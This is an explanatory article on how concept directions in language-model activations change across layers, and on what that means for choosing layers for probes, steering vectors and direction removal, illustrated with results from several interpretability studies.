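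Suppose a direction turns by 30° at every layer, always in the same plane. Its cosine similarity with the original direction is 0.87 after one layer, 0.5 after two, 0 after three and −1 after six. A probe from the original layer would do no better than chance after three layers, and after six it would rank negative examples above positive ones. A new probe fitted at each layer could still classify every example correctly. In a space with thousands of dimensions, each turn could instead be toward a new direction, perpendicular to all the previous ones. The cosine similarity would then be multiplied by 0.87 at each layer and would still be 0.65 after three.

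Researchers often fit a new probe at each layer and plot its score against depth. High scores at two layers show that some direction separates the classes at each layer, but the two directions could be at right angles. A researcher can compare the directions by computing their cosine similarity or by applying one layer's probe to the other layer's activations.

A probe trained at one layer can still work at a later layer even when the concept's directions at the two layers have low cosine similarity. Suppose the mean difference between the classes is (2, 0) at the earlier layer and (2, 6) at the later one. The cosine similarity is only 0.32, but the gap between the classes along (1, 0) is 2 at both layers, so the earlier probe will still work if the noise along that direction hasn't grown. A low cosine similarity can therefore mean that later layers added a lot to the original difference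 without erasing it.

### Where a concept is easiest to detect

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how clearly 35 open models separate seven concepts at each layer. His measure is

S = |d̄| / √((V₊ + V₋)/2),

where V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. S² is twice the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict steerability, so both measures peak at the same layer.

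In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, S peaked at layer 13 for negation, layer 24 for sentiment and layer 45 for credibility. For many concepts, S has more than one peak. Henry divides the layers at the low points between peaks and calls each section a concept allocation zone. This method puts every layer in a zone, so the existence of a zone is not evidence that the model does anything special there.

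A concept's direction differs considerably between the shallow and deep peaks. Henry compared the two directions in 34 combinations of model and concept. The average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, against about 0.02 for random directions. The directions therefore partly overlap, but a vector from one peak would be a poor substitute for a vector from the other.

The shallow direction may represent vocabulary and the deep one meaning. To test this, Henry compared both directions with the starting vectors of related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The cosine similarities were about 0.02 at both peaks. This result doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because the first few layers may transform information about words so that it no longer aligns with their starting vectors.

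Henry also predicted that concepts would peak in a similar order in different models. Across 29 models, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the overall order was only 0.05. It rose to 0.43 when he defined each concept's main peak by height alone, instead of by a score that also accounted for width. The best layer in one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the best layer in another.

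### How far the direction turns

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how concept directions change between layers in 29 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. He used 17 concepts, including formality, sarcasm and urgency, with about 250 pairs of paragraphs written by language models for each concept. He took the activation at the last token.

The cosine similarity between the directions at a zone's first and last layers averaged 0.285 across the 493 combinations of model and concept, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.10 in GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B. Within zones, neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7, or a turn of roughly 45°.

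Noise could produce some of this apparent turning. Henry split the pairs in half and computed a direction from each half at the layer where S peaked. In seven models, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. He didn't run this check at the first layer of a zone, where the estimate is probably noisier.

A rough calculation suggests that noise can't explain most of the change in direction. If independent estimates of the direction have a cosine similarity of r₁ at one layer and r₂ at another, noise alone would reduce the similarity between the layers to about √(r₁r₂). With r₂ at 0.97, r₁ would have to be about 0.08 to produce a similarity of 0.285. The Gemma-2-2B results call for more caution, because estimates from the two halves of its data had a similarity of only 0.76 even at the peak. Henry estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an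 equally stable direction.

The exact figure of 0.285 also depends on where the zones begin and end, because a wider zone gives a direction more layers in which to turn. Henry ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, so a complete reversal would count as no turn.

He argues that the direction settles by the end of a zone, but the evidence for this is weak. Where a zone ended before the model's last layer, the cosine similarity with the next layer averaged 0.828, a turn of about 34°. The direction is still turning at that point, though more slowly, and the next layer begins another zone in which it turns again. The other 45% of zones end at the last layer, which has no next layer to compare with, so the calculation compares a vector with itself and always gives 1.

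Henry also tested whether the layer just after a zone is a good place to intervene. He removed the part of each activation along the concept's direction and measured how much S fell at the model's last layer. Removing it just after the zone lowered S more than removing it at the peak in 341 of the 493 combinations (69%). However, the layer after the zone is deeper than the peak, so the model has fewer layers left to restore the concept.

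When he compared these layers with others at a similar depth, the advantage almost disappeared (263 of 493, or 53%). An earlier version of this control had shown a large advantage, but it compared removing the direction at several layers with removing it at only one. The later layer seems to help because of its depth, whether or not the direction has settled. These experiments measured separation inside the model, so they don't show which layer is best for changing its output.

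### What the difference of means misses at a fixed layer

A low probe score at some layer may reflect the method rather than the layer. Henry compared methods at the same layer for all 17 concepts in six models. He trained each on 400 texts and tested it on 100 others, keeping both members of a pair in the same set. The average AUROC was 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for linear discriminant analysis and 0.965 for the difference of means.

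Most of the gap between logistic regression and the difference of means came from a few concepts. In 54 of the 102 combinations, the difference of means scored at least 0.99, and logistic regression scored only 0.002 higher on average. In the 22 combinations where the difference of means scored below 0.95, logistic regression scored 0.119 higher. These weak results were mostly for deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation.

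For threat severity, causation and authorisation, logistic regression did at least as well as its own average. The activations therefore encoded the information linearly, but the line between the class means was a poor way to read it. This could be because unrelated attributes vary along the same line.

Deception was harder for both methods, with an AUROC of 0.880 for the difference of means and 0.976 for logistic regression. Henry suspects that flawed pairs are the cause. Human raters accepted only about 63% of the deception pairs they checked, because many of the negative texts expressed the opposite of deception instead of just lacking it. But the causation pairs had a similar acceptance rate and logistic regression classified them well, so flawed pairs can't be the whole explanation.

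The difference of means requires knowing which text in each pair is positive, which is also enough to train a classifier, though Henry presents the method as one for settings without labels. His comparison did not test steering or new kinds of text, where the difference of means has sometimes done better than a classifier.

He also tested the first principal component of the differences, without subtracting their mean. The difference of means had an AUROC 0.007 higher at the layer after the zone and 0.0045 higher at the peak, but the gap averaged 0.139 where the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.90. Using more pairs didn't close that larger gap, which suggests that variation between pairs was pulling the component away from the concept. For either method, the choice between the two layers made no clear difference to the AUROC, so a change in the concept's direction between them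 could not be detected from the AUROC alone.

### A probe that transfers from one layer but not another

Probes at two layers can also both score well on one dataset but score very differently on another. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes on questions about cause and effect from the CLadder dataset, using only questions that agreed with common sense. They then tested the probes on 80 questions that contradicted it, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

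At the best layer of each of the eight models, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The probe was also right more than 91.9% of the time at layers 8 and 16, which Ding and Zhang had chosen before searching for the best layer.

On CounterBench, another set of causal questions, a probe trained on CLadder was right 84.4% to 91.3% of the time at layer 24. At layer 16 it was right only 50.6% to 60.6% of the time, even though it had scored high on CLadder at that layer.

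One possible explanation is that the layer-16 probe relied on the format of the CLadder questions, while layer 24 represents the answer in a form that the two datasets share. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels in their original test were partly confounded with the format. Wording also mattered, as a probe trained on one of five phrasings and tested on another scored only 0.672 on average. Ding and Zhang describe the transfer test as preliminary, and two layers are too few to show where transfer begins.

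### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by a sweep. They divide the examples into three sets and use the first to compute a direction at every layer. They compare the layers on the second, the validation set, and report the chosen layer's result on the third, the test set. They normally compare probes by AUROC or accuracy. They should compare steering vectors by the change in the model's output, and check that the text remains coherent. The best layer can differ between the two criteria, as Bajwa and Poesio found for high-stakes requests and sycophancy.

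If the researcher chooses the layer that scores best on the test set, the reported score will be too high. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the probe's true accuracy is 70% at each of them, and the test set has 100 examples. Chance typically moves each measured accuracy up or down by about 4.6 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 32 layers would score nearly 80% on average. With 1,000 examples, it would score about 73%. In practice, neighbouring layers make similar errors on the same examples, so the inflation is usually smaller. Trying several steering strengths at every layer adds more chances to pick a lucky result.

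Henry checked for this kind of inflation in eight models by choosing the layer with one half of the pairs and running the rest of the experiment with the other half. The layer after the zone beat the peak in 83.6% of combinations, compared with 84.3% when the same half was used for both steps. But selecting with each half gave the same layer only 55.2% of the time. Several nearby layers evidently work about equally well, so the exact layer matters less than the general region.

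A validation set doesn't help if it is more like the training data than like the text on which the direction will be used. A sweep on CLadder alone could have chosen layer 16. To choose a layer for transfer, a researcher needs a second dataset for validation and a third for the final test. Ding and Zhang reported both layers for CounterBench because reporting only the better one would have meant choosing the layer on the test data.

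Testing every layer and strength can take a lot of compute for steering, because the model has to generate text for each combination. Many researchers therefore start in the middle of the network. According to Lee and colleagues, both probing and steering for sentiment and toxic language work best in middle layers and become less effective towards the end. Tan and colleagues instead used one layer per model for all their datasets. Fixing the layer avoids picking one that happens to score well by chance for each concept, but the fixed layer may work poorly for some concepts.

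The choice of layer also seems to matter more in some models than in others. Henry reports that in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, removing a concept's direction worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed. In the newer Qwen and Gemma models, the layer mattered more. These families differ in many other ways, so the cause is unclear.

### Using one vector at several layers

A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. Adding the same vector at five consecutive layers can therefore leave as much as five times the vector in the stream, so comparing this with adding it at one layer tests the effect of strength as well as location.

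How well a steering vector from one layer works at another depends on the angle between the concept's directions at the two layers. If the directions are 30° apart, a vector of length 1 contributes 0.87 along the new layer's direction and 0.5 at right angles to it. At 60° these figures are reversed, so more of the vector lies off the intended direction than along it. Reusing a vector is therefore safest across a few neighbouring layers whose directions have high cosine similarity, and the researcher should still measure its effect on the output.

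The alternative is to give each layer its own vector. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for risk-taking at each layer of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then added them to the activations across a band of middle layers. They scaled each vector by how much activations normally vary along it, because a vector of the same length can be a large change at one layer and a small one at another.

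The models played two games in which continuing could earn more but risked a loss, and they also answered questionnaires about personality and risk. Vectors built from descriptions of personalities and risk-takers shifted the questionnaire answers clearly more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests, but did so for behaviour in the games in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Kocielnik and colleagues steered the same layers for both, so a difference in steering depth can't explain the contrast.

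There is little direct evidence on whether a separate vector for each layer steers better than a single vector. Henry mentions a pilot by others that steered sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the deepest zone of layers, the single vector had almost no effect, while separate vectors had the strongest effect of any in the pilot. In shallower zones, the single vector had the stronger effect when the intervention was at one point. The pilot covered only one concept in one model, and nobody independently confirmed that the text remained coherent at the strongest setting.

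Removing a concept is different from adding one, and a single direction can sometimes work for removal at every layer. Arditi and colleagues removed one refusal direction throughout the network, and this worked in 13 open models. Removal subtracts only the activations' component along the direction, so it changes little at layers where that component is small.

Removing a concept's direction at several layers, using a separate direction for each, can work less well than removing it at one. Henry removed a concept's direction after each of its zones in three models. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2-XL, removing it at all of these layers reduced separation at the last layer less, on average, than removing it at the single best one. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it at all of them usually worked better. The weaker results are possibly because the first removal changes the later activations, so the directions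 computed from the unedited model no longer fit. Recomputing each direction after the previous removal would test this, but Henry has not yet done so.

### From small open models to larger ones

The direction turned in all 29 models in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, so it probably also turns in larger models of the same general design. How far it turns is much harder to predict. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average cosine similarity across a zone rose from 0.40 in the smallest model to 0.49 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.33 at 14 billion. Henry's study included no model above 14 billion parameters, no chat models and no mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

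Patterns found in a small sample of models can also disappear when more data is added. With 23 models, Henry found that the benefit of choosing the layer after a zone depended on the type of attention (p = 0.022). With 29 models and some repeated measurements, the difference between attention types was no longer significant (p = 0.462).

Evidence from large commercial models is scarce because outside researchers can't read their activations. Henry cites a study by Sofroniew and colleagues of 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the concepts' geometry was stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. This is compatible with his own results if all the emotion vectors turn together, because the angles between them would stay the same. The same emotions could then resemble each other at every depth, even though a probe for any one of them would have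 to change from layer to layer.
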